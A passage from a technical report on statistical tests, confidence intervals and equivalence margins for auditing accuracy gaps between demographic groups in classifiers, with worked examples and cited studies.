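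Many statisticians think Fisher's exact test is too cautious. The number of wrong answers has to be a whole number, so the p-value moves in jumps. With 117 wrong answers overall, 17 in group B gives p = 0.040 and 16 gives p = 0.087, with no possible value between them. An auditor who uses a threshold of 0.05 is in effect using 0.04. With ten people in group B and 100 wrong answers overall, the classifier has to be wrong about at least 4 of the ten before p falls below 0.05, and that happens by chance only 1.2% of the time. D'Agostino and colleagues called the test extremely conservative for this reason.

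Little (1989), in *Testing the Equality of Two Independent Binomial Proportions*, replied that D'Agostino and colleagues had measured Fisher's test against the wrong standard. The test treats the total number of wrong answers, 117, as fixed, but they imagined repeating the whole audit, in which case the total would vary. Little found the arguments for holding it fixed persuasive. He also objected to judging tests on whole-number data by a fixed threshold such as 0.05. But he acknowledged that the arguments for fixing the total can lead much further, to the principle that evidence depends only on the data that occurred. Anyone who accepts that principle has to give up significance tests, because a p-value includes the probability of more extreme results that didn't occur.

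One compromise is the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and lowers the p-value in the running example to 0.033. Another is Barnard's test, which lets the total number of wrong answers vary. *Tests for 2 x 2 Tables in Clinical Trials* (Hasselblad and Lokhnygina, 2007) compared five tests and found that, for certain sample sizes, both keep the false alarm rate at the stated level and detect real differences more often than Fisher's test does.

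The chi-square test uses the same table of right and wrong answers. It compares each count with the count expected if both groups had the same accuracy, which is 89.4 right and 10.6 wrong for group B, and 893.6 right and 106.4 wrong for group A. For each of the four counts, the auditor squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. The sum is 4.69, the square of the pooled z of 2.16, and the p-value is again 0.03, because the chi-square and pooled z-tests are equivalent when there are two groups. Some programs apply Yates's correction, which shrinks the differences before squaring them and here raises the p-value to 0.046. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina found the corrected test always inferior to Fisher's test.

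A chi-square test can handle a larger table than a z-test can. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Equal Confusion Fairness*, apply it to the whole confusion matrix, comparing the groups' shares of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives at once. They warn that the expected counts must be large enough, and cite the statistician William Cochran's rule of at least 5 in 80% of the cells and at least 1 in every cell.

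Their test can find a difference between groups even when Δ is zero. In Berk and colleagues' parole table, for example, the chi-square statistic is exactly zero for accuracy but 69.4 for the full confusion matrices. The second result has a p-value far below the 0.01 that Gursoy and Kakadiaris give as an example threshold. They then measure the strength of the association with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.17 for this table.

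Two-thirds of the men in the table fail on parole, compared with half of the women, and this difference alone makes the confusion matrices different. Even a perfect classifier would fail the test whenever the base rates differ and the sample is large enough. So the test can show that the groups' results differ in some way, but it can't replace a test of the accuracy gap.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates the p-value by shuffling group labels instead of using a formula. The auditor computes the observed gap, then shuffles the labels at random so that 100 of the 1,100 cases become "group B", and computes the gap again. After a few thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the observed one. For accuracy, this approximates Fisher's exact test, which covers all possible shuffles instead of a random sample. In the running example, both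 methods give a p-value of 0.040.

DiCiccio and colleagues like permutation tests because the same program can test any measure, but they also show how the tests can go wrong. Shuffling assumes that the two groups are identical in every respect, while auditors usually want to know whether one measure is equal in groups that may differ in other ways. This mismatch doesn't arise for accuracy, because groups with equal accuracy have the same distribution of right and wrong answers. DiCiccio and colleagues confirm that the plain permutation test is valid for comparing two simple proportions.

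False negative rates are different because only positive cases count towards them. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 people with base rates of 80% and 20%, and a classifier that was right for 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives in each group. Both groups therefore had a false negative rate of 10%, but the plain permutation test found a significant difference in 12.2% of simulations instead of the intended 5%.

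The real groups had about 160 and 40 positives, but shuffling gave each group about 100. Gaps vary less between two samples of 100 than between samples of 160 and 40, so the shuffled gaps varied about 20% less than real ones would, which made ordinary gaps look unusual.

Their solution is to studentize, dividing the observed gap and each shuffled gap by an estimate of its own standard error. This reduced the false alarms to 4.9%. A bootstrap, which resamples cases from each group with replacement, did worse, at 10.8%. They also tested FairTest, an open-source package that shuffles without studentizing. In simulated data where a personal attribute was uncorrelated with a model's errors, FairTest's method detected a correlation 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the studentized method.

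When the measure is accuracy, studentizing reintroduces the lopsidedness of Welch's test, because it divides each shuffled gap by a standard error from separate variances. Shuffles that give group B only 5 or 6 errors now count as more extreme than the real data, and the p-value rises from 0.040 to about 0.10. An auditor who tests Δ can shuffle without studentizing, but should studentize when testing false negative rates on the same data.

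### Choosing a test in advance

These are the p-values that the different tests give for the same 7-point gap:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Permutation test, studentized with separate variances | 0.10 |
| Welch's t-test | 0.075 |
| Chi-square with Yates's correction | 0.046 |
| Logistic regression (likelihood ratio) | 0.043 |
| Fisher's exact test, or plain permutation test | 0.040 |
| Fisher's test, mid-p version | 0.033 |
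| Pooled z-test, chi-square test or Student's t-test | 0.030 |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) notes that there is no consensus method for comparing two proportions, although there is one for comparing two normal distributions with equal variance. The evidence is about equally weak whether p is 0.03 or 0.075. If the classifier had got one more person in group B right, the pooled test would have given 0.06. Someone could run several tests and report the one with the result they prefer, and the simplest protection is to name the test before looking at the data.

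For accuracy, the chi-square test is a reasonable default when every group has at least 5 right and 5 wrong answers. Fisher's test (preferably the mid-p version) is safer when any group has fewer of either. *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives similar advice, recommending Fisher's test for tiny tables, two-proportion or chi-square tests for differences in rates, and Welch's test as the default for roughly continuous outcomes, such as waiting times or the severity of errors. When both groups are large and the gap is small, all of these tests give nearly the same result.

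All of these tests assume that the cases are independent. Park and colleagues' repeated runs on the same people appear to break this assumption, and switching to another of the tests would not fix the problem.

### Adding an effect size

Even a well-chosen test will flag a trivial gap if the sample is large enough. One response is to require a minimum gap size as well as statistical significance, as *Differential Parity* does. It takes two sets of decisions about the same people, subtracts one from the other for each person, and uses Welch's test to compare the average difference in the two groups. It measures the size of the gap with Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation of the individual differences. The method reports a bias only if p is at most 0.05 and d is at least 0.2 in absolute value, which is a "small" effect by convention.

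The paper applies this to five professors who rated 148 applicants to a PhD programme in 2022. Compared with the committee's final ratings, one professor underrated applicants who had a US degree, with a d of 0.52 and a p-value that rounds to zero, so the method flagged a bias. Another professor's d was 0.27, above the limit, but p was 0.10, so the method flagged nothing. In a separate data set of 5,500 photographs, one person's ratings of men and women differed from the average rater's with a p-value that rounds to zero, but d was only 0.13, below the limit.

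Differential parity can also compare a classifier's predictions with the true outcomes, but this doesn't measure an accuracy gap because false positives and false negatives cancel out. For each person, the prediction minus the outcome is 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 for a correct prediction, and the method averages these differences within each group. In the parole table, the average is 0 for women, who have 200 of each error, and −0.13 for men, who have 200 false positives and 400 false negatives. Welch's test gives t ≈ 5.2 and d is 0.21, so the method flags a bias although Δ is zero. Conversely, if each group's errors in the running example split evenly between false positives and false negatives, both averages would be zero and the method would miss the 7-point gap.

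An auditor can still apply the two-part rule directly to right and wrong answers. In the running example, d is 0.07 divided by 0.308, or 0.23, which passes the size limit. The gap then counts with the pooled z-test but not with Welch's t-test. The method also allows a z-test with the same separate variances once there are more than 30 cases in total, but that minimum wouldn't help with the perfect score for ten people, since that audit had 1,010 cases.

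Statisticians also disagree on how to calculate d. *Always use Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test*, a blog post connected to the paper by Delacre and colleagues, recommends pairing Welch's test with an effect size that doesn't pool the standard deviations, but differential parity pools them. Averaging the two variances instead gives a d of 0.205 in the running example, so the gap only just passes.

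A limit on d doesn't correspond to any fixed number of percentage points. Two equally large groups with accuracies of 90% and 85% have a d of 0.15, so the rule would never flag that 5-point gap, even with a million people in each group. Accuracies of 99% and 95% have a d of 0.24, so the rule would flag that 4-point gap as soon as it was significant. This is partly reasonable, because one group's error rate is five times the other's in the second case and only one and a half times in the first. But a hospital or bank that adopts the rule should know that it can accept a larger percentage-point gap than one it rejects.

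## Reporting a confidence interval and a tolerable margin

The tests in the last table give p-values between 0.03 and 0.10 for the same 7-point gap, so a yes-or-no verdict depends on which test the auditor picked. The auditor can instead report the estimated gap and how far off that estimate could be. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) argue for this in *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, which is about learning analytics, a field that uses student data to predict outcomes such as dropping out. They think no useful educational algorithm is entirely free of bias, so researchers should estimate how much there is rather than declare it present or absent.

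One study simulated classifiers that make mistakes equally often in two groups and measured the gap between the groups, to show how unreliable a single number can be. The simulations varied the size of the smaller group, the share of positive cases and the error rate, with 100 runs of each combination. In one setting, 30% of 1,000 students were positive and the classifier mislabelled 10% of each group. When the smaller group had 10 students, the middle 90% of the measured gaps in false positive rate (the share of actual negatives labelled positive) ran from −11.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

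### Welch's interval and Newcombe's interval

The rough interval from the start of this report, −0.6 to 14.6 points, is called a Wald interval. Welch's interval uses the same standard error as Welch's test, and replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with the matching value from the t-distribution, which is 1.98 for 112 degrees of freedom:

0.07 ± 1.98 × 0.0389 = −0.007 to 0.147

Both intervals are symmetric, and both take group B's variance from the 83% that the auditor observed. This works badly in small groups. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, calculated how often different 95% intervals contain the true gap. With 10 cases per group, the Wald interval contained it only 92–94% of the time in most settings, and less often when the proportions were above 95% or below 5%. It generally needed about 100 cases per group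 to come close to 95%, and unequal group sizes made it worse. If a classifier is right for all 20 people in each group, the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0. PSI AIMS's software guide, *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, advises against the Wald interval but notes that one R function offers no other method.

Newcombe's interval starts from a better interval for each group's own accuracy, the Wilson interval. It keeps every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, and it calculates the standard error from the possible accuracy, not the observed one. With z = 1.96, its limits are

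(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of cases. For the running example this gives

- Group A: 0.880 to 0.917
- Group B: 0.745 to 0.891

Group B's interval extends 8.5 points below the observed 83% but only 6.1 points above it, because results vary less from sample to sample when the true accuracy is closer to 100%.

Newcombe's method then combines the two intervals. The true gap is smaller than the measured one if group A's true accuracy is lower than it looked or group B's is higher, so the lower limit uses the distances in those two directions. The upper limit uses the opposite distances:

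- Lower limit: 0.07 − √((0.900 − 0.880)² + (0.891 − 0.830)²) ≈ 0.006
- Upper limit: 0.07 + √((0.917 − 0.900)² + (0.830 − 0.745)²) ≈ 0.157

Welch's interval includes zero and Newcombe's doesn't. If the gap were zero, group B's true accuracy would be close to 90%, and its measured accuracy in a sample of 100 people would vary less than Welch's formula assumes. The pooled z-test also calculates the variance as if there were no gap, which is why its result is also significant.

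The two intervals still support nearly the same conclusion. Their lower limits fall on different sides of zero but are only 1.3 points apart. Both intervals are compatible with a negligible true gap and with one of about 15 points. If the classifier had been right about one more person in group B, Newcombe's interval would also have included zero.

Fagerland and colleagues show the same thing with a real trial, in which 7 of 34 children with cardiac arrest survived for 24 hours after a standard dose of epinephrine and 1 of 34 after a high dose. They calculated seven intervals for the 18-point difference. Six had lower limits between 1.2 and 2.9 points, and the seventh, from an exact method they consider overly conservative, ran from −6.9 to 41 points.

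For an accuracy gap, Newcombe's interval is a good default. Fagerland and colleagues found that it copes well with unequal groups, although it needs about 40 cases in each group when both accuracies are close to 100%. A simpler alternative, the Agresti–Caffo interval, adds one right and one wrong answer to each group and then uses the Wald formula. In the running example it gives −0.1 to 15.2 points. (Some researchers prefer Bayesian intervals for very small groups, and an auditor who compares many groups may need wider, simultaneous intervals.)

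### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling from the auditor's own data. In the running example it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 cases at random from group A's results, putting each case back before drawing the next, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 100 cases from group B's results in the same way.
3. Subtract the accuracy of the second sample from the accuracy of the first.
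4. Repeat these steps 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 gaps and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits.

The result is roughly −0.3 to 14.9 points. Drawing separately from each group keeps the group sizes at 1,000 and 100. If the auditor drew 1,100 cases from the combined data, the number from group B would vary between rounds, and a very small group could have no cases in some rounds.

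The bootstrap is most useful for measures without a simple formula. One is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*, used it for every kind of measure, including gaps between groups. In their largest data set, a heart-rhythm risk score flagged women aged 65–74 as high-risk much less often than men of the same age. The difference was −33.1 points, with a 95% interval from −33.3 to −32.9. They used only 100 rounds, so just two or three lay beyond each limit, but with so many patients the interval would be narrow anyway. (Choi and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, bias audits don't report confidence intervals. This one did.)

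Choi and colleagues also recommend the bootstrap when a group is small and researchers can't collect more data, and Wang suggests that it may be easier to justify than the normal approximation for rates with small denominators. For accuracy this is poor advice, because resampling can't produce mistakes that the sample doesn't contain. Suppose again that the classifier is right for 900 of 1,000 people in group A and all 10 people in group B. Every resample of group B is 10 out of 10, so the bootstrap interval runs from about −11.9 to −8.1 points and seems to prove that the classifier works better for group B. Newcombe's interval runs from −12.0 to 17.8 points. Having one error among the ten would not help much, because about 35% of resamples would leave it out.

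### Two intervals that overlap

Two groups' accuracy intervals can overlap even when there is a real gap between the groups. Many reports give each group's accuracy with its own interval, and readers often conclude from overlap that there is no real gap, an inference Wang warns against. In the running example, the Wilson intervals are 88.0–91.7% for group A and 74.5–89.1% for group B. They overlap, but Newcombe's interval for the gap, which uses the same limits, excludes zero.

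The overlap check is too strict because it adds the distances from each estimate to the near end of its interval. Group A's interval reaches 2.0 points below its estimate and group B's reaches 6.1 points above, a total of 8.1 points, so the intervals overlap despite the 7-point gap. But for chance to create the gap that way, one sample's accuracy would have to be too high and the other's too low, both by nearly those full distances, which is unlikely. Newcombe's formula therefore squares the distances, adds them and takes the square root, which gives 6.4 points, less than the gap.

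The difference is larger when the groups are equal in size. If a classifier is right for 90% of 400 people and 85% of another 400, the separate Wald intervals are 87.1–92.9% and 81.5–88.5%, which overlap by more than a point. Yet the interval for the gap is 0.4 to 9.6 points, which excludes zero. When the separate intervals don't overlap, the interval for the gap always excludes zero.

### Intervals used as significance tests

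Choi and colleagues tried their recommendations on the records of 3,630 students, about 60% of whom had graduated and 40% had dropped out. They trained a simple model on 70% of the students to predict who would graduate, and tested it on the rest. Among students who had dropped out, the model wrongly predicted graduation for 67.9% of the women and 61.6% of the men. Newcombe's interval for this 6.3-point gap is −2.8 to 15.3 points. The gap in AUC was 0.032, with a bootstrap interval from −0.004 to 0.069.

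(The second interval is probably too narrow. They say that each resample contained 3,630 students, which would include the ones they trained the model on. The roughly 1,090 test students alone would give an interval nearly twice as wide.)

They prefer intervals to p-values because researchers often read a large p-value as evidence of no bias, especially when a group is small. But they then check whether each interval includes zero and conclude that they can't reject equality. Elsewhere they suggest that if an interval is wide and includes zero, researchers might cautiously interpret the model as fair, with considerable uncertainty. That repeats the mistake they warn about, because an interval from −2.8 to 15.3 points is no more evidence of fairness than of a 12-point gap. An interval is more useful than a p-value because its far end shows how large the gap could be, and a reader who checks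 only for zero ignores that information.

In the running example, the upper end of the confidence interval is a gap of about 15 points. If the gap were that large, the classifier would be wrong about two and a half times as often for group B as for group A. An auditor can use the upper end only after deciding how large a gap is tolerable.

### Equivalence testing

In equivalence testing, the auditor first sets a margin, the largest gap that would be tolerable. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as the margin, in either direction. The classifier passes only if the data make this implausible, whereas an ordinary significance test lets it pass unless there is evidence of a gap.

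The standard version, which Schuirmann introduced in drug regulation in 1987, consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 10 points, one tests whether the gap is below 10 points and the other whether it is above −10 points:

- Below 10 points: (0.10 − 0.07) / 0.0389 ≈ 0.77, p ≈ 0.22
- Above −10 points: (0.07 + 0.10) / 0.0389 ≈ 4.4, p < 0.001

Both p-values have to be below 0.05, so the classifier in the running example doesn't pass. A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer more simply, because the classifier passes exactly when the whole interval lies inside the margin. Welch's 90% interval is 0.5 to 13.5 points, which extends past 10. (The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each test leaves 5% in one tail. The true gap can't be above 10 points and below −10 points at once, so the risk of a false pass stays at 5%.)

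The classifier doesn't clearly fail either, since most of the interval is inside the margin. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) uses three verdicts. A system passes if the interval lies entirely inside the margin and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information". The table applies these verdicts to four invented audits, including the running example.

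| Correct in A | Correct in B | Gap | 90% Welch interval | Welch's test | Verdict at 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 of 1,000,000 | 898,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Significant | Pass |
| 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 0 | −13.2 to 13.2 | Not significant | Insufficient information |
| 900 of 1,000 | 83 of 100 | 7 | 0.5 to 13.5 | Not significant | Insufficient information |
| 900 of 1,000 | 350 of 500 | 20 | 16.3 to 23.7 | Significant | Fail |

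The first two rows show that statistical significance differs from practical importance. The first classifier's gap is statistically significant but tiny. The second classifier's gap is not significant, but 30 people per group are too few to rule out a gap of 13 points.

The health technology company Anterior used this approach on its product, which recommends whether an insurer should approve a treatment or send the request to a human reviewer. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compares the product's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. The margin for gaps in the error rate was 5 percentage points, and the intervals were 95%, which makes the test stricter than 90% intervals would. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the interval for the gap, −1.7 to 0.7 points, was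 well within the margin.

Only 920 records mentioned the patient's race. The error rates were 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, and the interval for the difference, −4.8 to 3.7 points, was also inside the margin. But Selvaraj and colleagues called the result inconclusive, for two reasons. When they adjusted for the insurer's guideline and one other patient characteristic, the intervals widened and crossed the margin, for example −4.7 to 5.5 points. The audit also had only a 51% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

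The wider intervals are a good reason for caution. The power calculation adds little, because the interval already shows how precise the audit was. BEBAC's *Post hoc Power*, a guide for people who run drug trials, says that calculating power after a study is of limited value unless the study failed and someone wants to design another. Using high power to argue that there is no gap is worse. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) calls it logically flawed to claim that an effect is absent because a result was non-significant and the sample was large.

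The margin deserves more scrutiny than the intervals. Selvaraj and colleagues say that 5 points is the smallest difference considered material in this kind of work, but they don't derive it. With error rates of about 6%, a classifier could pass even if its error rate were nearly twice as high for one group as for another.

### Margins from drug testing

Lo, Datta and Salami (2024), in *Bringing practical statistical science to AI and predictive model fairness testing*, propose borrowing equivalence testing from medicine. They too object that fixed limits ignore sampling error. Their method tests whether the data support the claim that the metric falls within the acceptable range, and it includes a power calculation for planning.

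The medical model for comparing a confidence interval with a tolerable margin is bioequivalence, the standard for showing that two versions of a drug work alike in the body. According to *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration accepts bioequivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' geometric means (a kind of average) falls between 80% and 125%.

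The logic of this rule applies to classifiers, but its numerical limits don't. In the running example, group B's accuracy is 0.92 times group A's, with a 90% interval from about 0.85 to 0.995. The classifier would pass the drug rule, although it doesn't pass with a margin of 10 points and is wrong 1.7 times as often for group B as for group A. The interval for the ratio of error rates is about 1.14 to 2.52, so applying the same limits to that ratio would give an inconclusive result.

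A margin taken from the four-fifths rule has similar problems. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, point out that courts use statistical tests after the fact to decide whether a practice has had an effect that needs further scrutiny. Developers who use such a test as a fairness metric optimize their models for it in advance. A company could tune a classifier until it just met the limit, and meeting the limit would then be little evidence that the remaining gap was acceptable.

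Huang and Hooker's own audit shows how much the margin can matter. They examined car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois and compared zip codes that were mostly non-white with white ones, after controlling for the state's measure of risk and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. They required the price ratio to lie between 0.80 and 1.25 and the price difference to be below 5% of the average premium, or $18.51 a year. All 34 companies failed, with gaps of $34 to $158. But the company with the smallest gap charged 9.1% more in minority zip codes, with an interval far inside the ratio limits. It failed only because of the dollar limit. Huang and Hooker took both limits from regulators' proposals and say that a basis in the actual cost to consumers would be stronger. (They also treat the audit as an illustration, because it used quotes for one standard driver and inferred race from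 the census.)

### Regulators need decisions

The main objection to reporting only an interval is that a regulator has to approve or reject a product, and a hospital has to decide whether to use it. An interval from −0.7 to 14.7 points doesn't settle either decision, and a company can always quote the end it prefers.

Drug regulators face the same problem and solve it by fixing a margin in advance. As BEBAC explains, the outcome of a bioequivalence study is yes or no, depending on whether the confidence interval lies entirely inside the range set by that margin. The interval also shows how close the result was.

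This reply works only if the auditor sets the margin before seeing the interval. An auditor who has already seen the interval of 0.5 to 13.5 points could set the margin at 14 and announce a pass. Huang and Hooker therefore want the margins, the significance level and the method for calculating standard errors recorded before anyone looks at the data.

The choice of test also determines who has the burden of proof. A company benefits from a small audit under a significance test, because a small audit rarely finds a gap. An equivalence test requires evidence that the gap is within the tolerable margin, which a small audit can't provide, so the company has a reason to pay for a larger one. Huang and Hooker think the company should have this burden when it controls the system.

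Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, assume the opposite, that the gap is tolerable until the data show otherwise. For a formal finding against a company, they require the lower confidence limit to be above the margin, which keeps the risk of a false accusation at about 5% or less. In the running example, the one-sided 95% limit from Welch's method is 0.5 points, far below the margin of 10, so there would be no violation. The classifier could therefore be refused a certificate of fairness without the data justifying a penalty. They also offer a more sensitive test for early warnings, which misses fewer real problems but raises more false alarms near the margin.

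A yes-or-no rule must count such cases as either a pass or a fail. Drug regulators count them against the manufacturer, which can run a larger trial. A larger test may be impossible for a classifier if the group is small, and a rule that fails every product for lack of data could keep useful ones from the people it is meant to protect. Huang and Hooker argue that a verdict of insufficient information should instead trigger more data collection or an escalation procedure that the parties agreed on beforehand. Wang adds that when an interval includes both no gap and a large one, auditors should consider whether the potential harm justifies acting before there is better evidence.

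## Whether an accuracy gap shows unfairness

A larger audit can show how big a gap is, but not what causes it. Suppose a test of 100,000 people from each group confirms the 7-point gap in the running example. Many fairness researchers would still not call the classifier unfair until they knew why it was less accurate for group B. The classifier might be worse at recognizing group B's cases, or group B might have more of the kinds of cases it gets wrong in every group. The recorded outcomes for group B might also be less reliable. Any of these could produce a Δ of 7 points.

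### How base rates affect accuracy

The base rate of a group is the share of its members who are truly positive. If the classifier finds a certain share of the positives (the true positive rate, TPR), then its correct positive answers make up base rate × TPR of the whole group. Its correct negative answers make up (1 − base rate) × TNR, where TNR is the true negative rate, the share of negatives that it labels correctly. Accuracy is the sum:

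accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × TNR

Suppose a screening test finds 70% of sick people and clears 95% of healthy people in both of two groups, but the disease affects 10% of one group and 40% of the other:

- Base rate 0.1: 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.925
- Base rate 0.4: 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.85

The accuracy gap is 7.5 points, even though sick people are equally likely to be detected in both groups and healthy people are equally likely to get a correct negative result. The gap arises because the test is worse at recognizing sick people than healthy ones, and the second group has more sick people.

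Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, give the general rule. When the groups have the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate, the accuracy gap is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between those two error rates, here 0.3 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.075. The gap is zero if the two error rates are equal, which is why Δ was zero in Berk and colleagues' parole table even though a larger share of the men failed on parole. For both sexes, the classifier misclassified 40% of the people who failed and 40% of those who succeeded.

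Δ can also be zero when a classifier treats two groups very differently. Suppose that half of each group is positive, and that the classifier has these rates:

- Group 1: TPR 0.9, TNR 0.7, accuracy 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8
- Group 2: TPR 0.7, TNR 0.9, accuracy 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8

If this were a cancer test, it would miss three times as many cancers in group 2 and raise three times as many false alarms in group 1. Real chest X-ray models show a similar pattern. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* measured how often a model wrongly reported "no finding" for a sick patient and how often it made the opposite mistake. Groups with more of one error tended to have fewer of the other. The rate of wrong "no finding" reports differed by about 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

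### When to expect equal accuracy

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, by Stephen Pfohl and colleagues, argues that even the best possible model, trained and tested on unlimited representative data, will generally not perform equally well for every group, because the groups differ. Unequal living conditions, for example, lead to differences in health.

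Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to sort these differences. In some problems the inputs cause the outcome, as when high blood pressure leads to a stroke, while in others the outcome causes the inputs, as when a disease produces symptoms. In each kind of problem, groups can differ in two basic ways, and real groups can differ in both.

| Type of difference | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Invented example |
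|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of input is | The risk for people with the same inputs | One group is older, but people of the same age have the same risk of a stroke |
| Outcome shift | The risk for people with the same inputs | How common each kind of input is | Pollution, which nobody recorded, raises one group's risk |
| Label shift | The base rate | How the outcome shows up in the inputs | A disease is more common in one group but has the same symptoms |
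| Presentation shift | How the outcome shows up in the inputs | The base rate | A disease has different symptoms in one group |

The best possible model does not guarantee equal performance in any of these settings. Under covariate shift, for example, one group may have a higher proportion of old people than another. If a young person's risk of a stroke is 1% and an old person's is 50%, the best prediction is right 99% of the time for the young person and 50% of the time for the old one. The model will be less accurate for the group with more old people, and further training can't change that.

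However, the model should perform equally well across groups once the auditor controls for the right variable. Under covariate shift, it should be equally accurate for people with the same inputs. Under label shift, as in the screening test above, it should perform equally well for people with the same true outcome, provided that it doesn't use group membership. If the model is the best possible one for each group, it should perform equally well in every setting for people with the same predicted risk.

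### Reweighting the test cases

An auditor can check such an explanation by weighting the cases in the whole test set so that they resemble group B in one respect, such as the base rate, and then comparing the weighted accuracy with the accuracy in group B. If the two match after weighting for the base rate, the difference in base rates can account for the gap.

The running example specifies only how many answers were right, so the 83 right answers in group B could have come about in many ways. Here are two:

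| | Group A | Group B, version 1 | Group B, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives labelled correctly | 140 of 200 (70%) | 34 of 48 (71%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Negatives labelled correctly | 760 of 800 (95%) | 49 of 52 (94%) | 73 of 80 (91%) |
| All correct answers | 900 of 1,000 | 83 of 100 | 83 of 100 |

In version 1, 48% of group B is positive, compared with 22.5% of all 1,100 cases. To match group B's base rate, the auditor counts each positive case about 2.13 times and each negative case about 0.67 times. The weighted accuracy is 83.1%, almost exactly the accuracy in group B, so group B's higher base rate explains the gap. In version 2, both groups have a base rate of 20%, so weighting leaves accuracy over all cases at 89.4% and the gap remains. The classifier misses half of the positives in group B, compared with 30% in group A.

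Testing whether the remaining difference is zero amounts to a conditional independence test. The null hypothesis is that once the auditor knows a case's true outcome (or whatever else the weights hold constant), its group adds no information about the model's score and the outcome. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) used a related technique, resampling the test set, to study differences by race and sex.

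Pfohl and colleagues tried reweighting on US census data, with models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in the inputs explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups for income, but generally not for insurance. Adding each person's group as an input to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having public insurance depending on their group.

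A serious weakness of reweighting, which Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can remove a gap that a better model would have closed. If a company trains a model on very few people from group B, the model may never learn to recognize a pattern that is common in B but rare in A. It will then be equally bad at that pattern in both groups, so the gap disappears once the auditor weights the data to match B's inputs. When reweighting removes a gap, it therefore shows where the gap comes from, but not that it was unavoidable. The auditor also has to choose what to hold constant, which requires some knowledge of what causes what. If people were selected for the data in a biased way, the check can fail unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about the selection.

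### Worse models and harder cases

To find out whether a gap is avoidable, the auditor has to compare the model with the best possible model using the same inputs. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) describes two reasons why a medical model may do worse for one group. The model may fall short of what is achievable for that group, or the task may be harder for that group.

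*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) makes this distinction precise by splitting each group's average error into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available inputs. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the extra error from a typical trained model's systematic departures from that best predictor. Variance is the error that arises because the developers happened to train on one sample and not another. The gap between two groups is then the absolute value of

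(difference in noise) + (difference in bias) + (difference in variance)

More data from the worse-served group reduces variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias, but neither affects noise. If the groups' noise differs, a zero gap on average requires either extra errors for the better-served group or better information.

Petersen and colleagues cite chest X-ray models that diagnosed some diseases less well in women than in men, even when trained only on women. This may be because breast tissue partly obscures the chest in these images. Women's hormone levels fluctuate more than men's, so in tasks where those levels matter, a model without hormone measurements will probably do worse for women. In both examples the remedy is to collect better inputs, because more records of the same kind wouldn't help much.

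The cause of an accuracy gap matters because some methods force the groups' error rates to be equal. When one group's cases are harder, such a method can succeed only by making the model worse for the other group, which researchers call levelling down.

### The accounting identity

Differences in base rates also limit which kinds of equality a classifier can achieve at once. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, had a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. Critics replied that its high-risk label was about equally reliable for both. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that if an imperfect classifier's positive predictions are equally reliable in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rate or false negative rate must differ between them.

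Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much inequality there has to be. They consider two kinds. Miscalibration means that people with the same risk score have different true risks depending on their group. Imbalance means that people with the same true outcome get different average scores depending on their group. For yes-or-no outcomes, the identity is

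weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × (group's share of positives − group's share of negatives)

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome (1 or 0). The weights are larger for scores and outcomes that are common and in which both groups are well represented. The identity requires the scores to be right on average for the whole population, so that, for example, 30% of all people with a score of 0.3 are positive.

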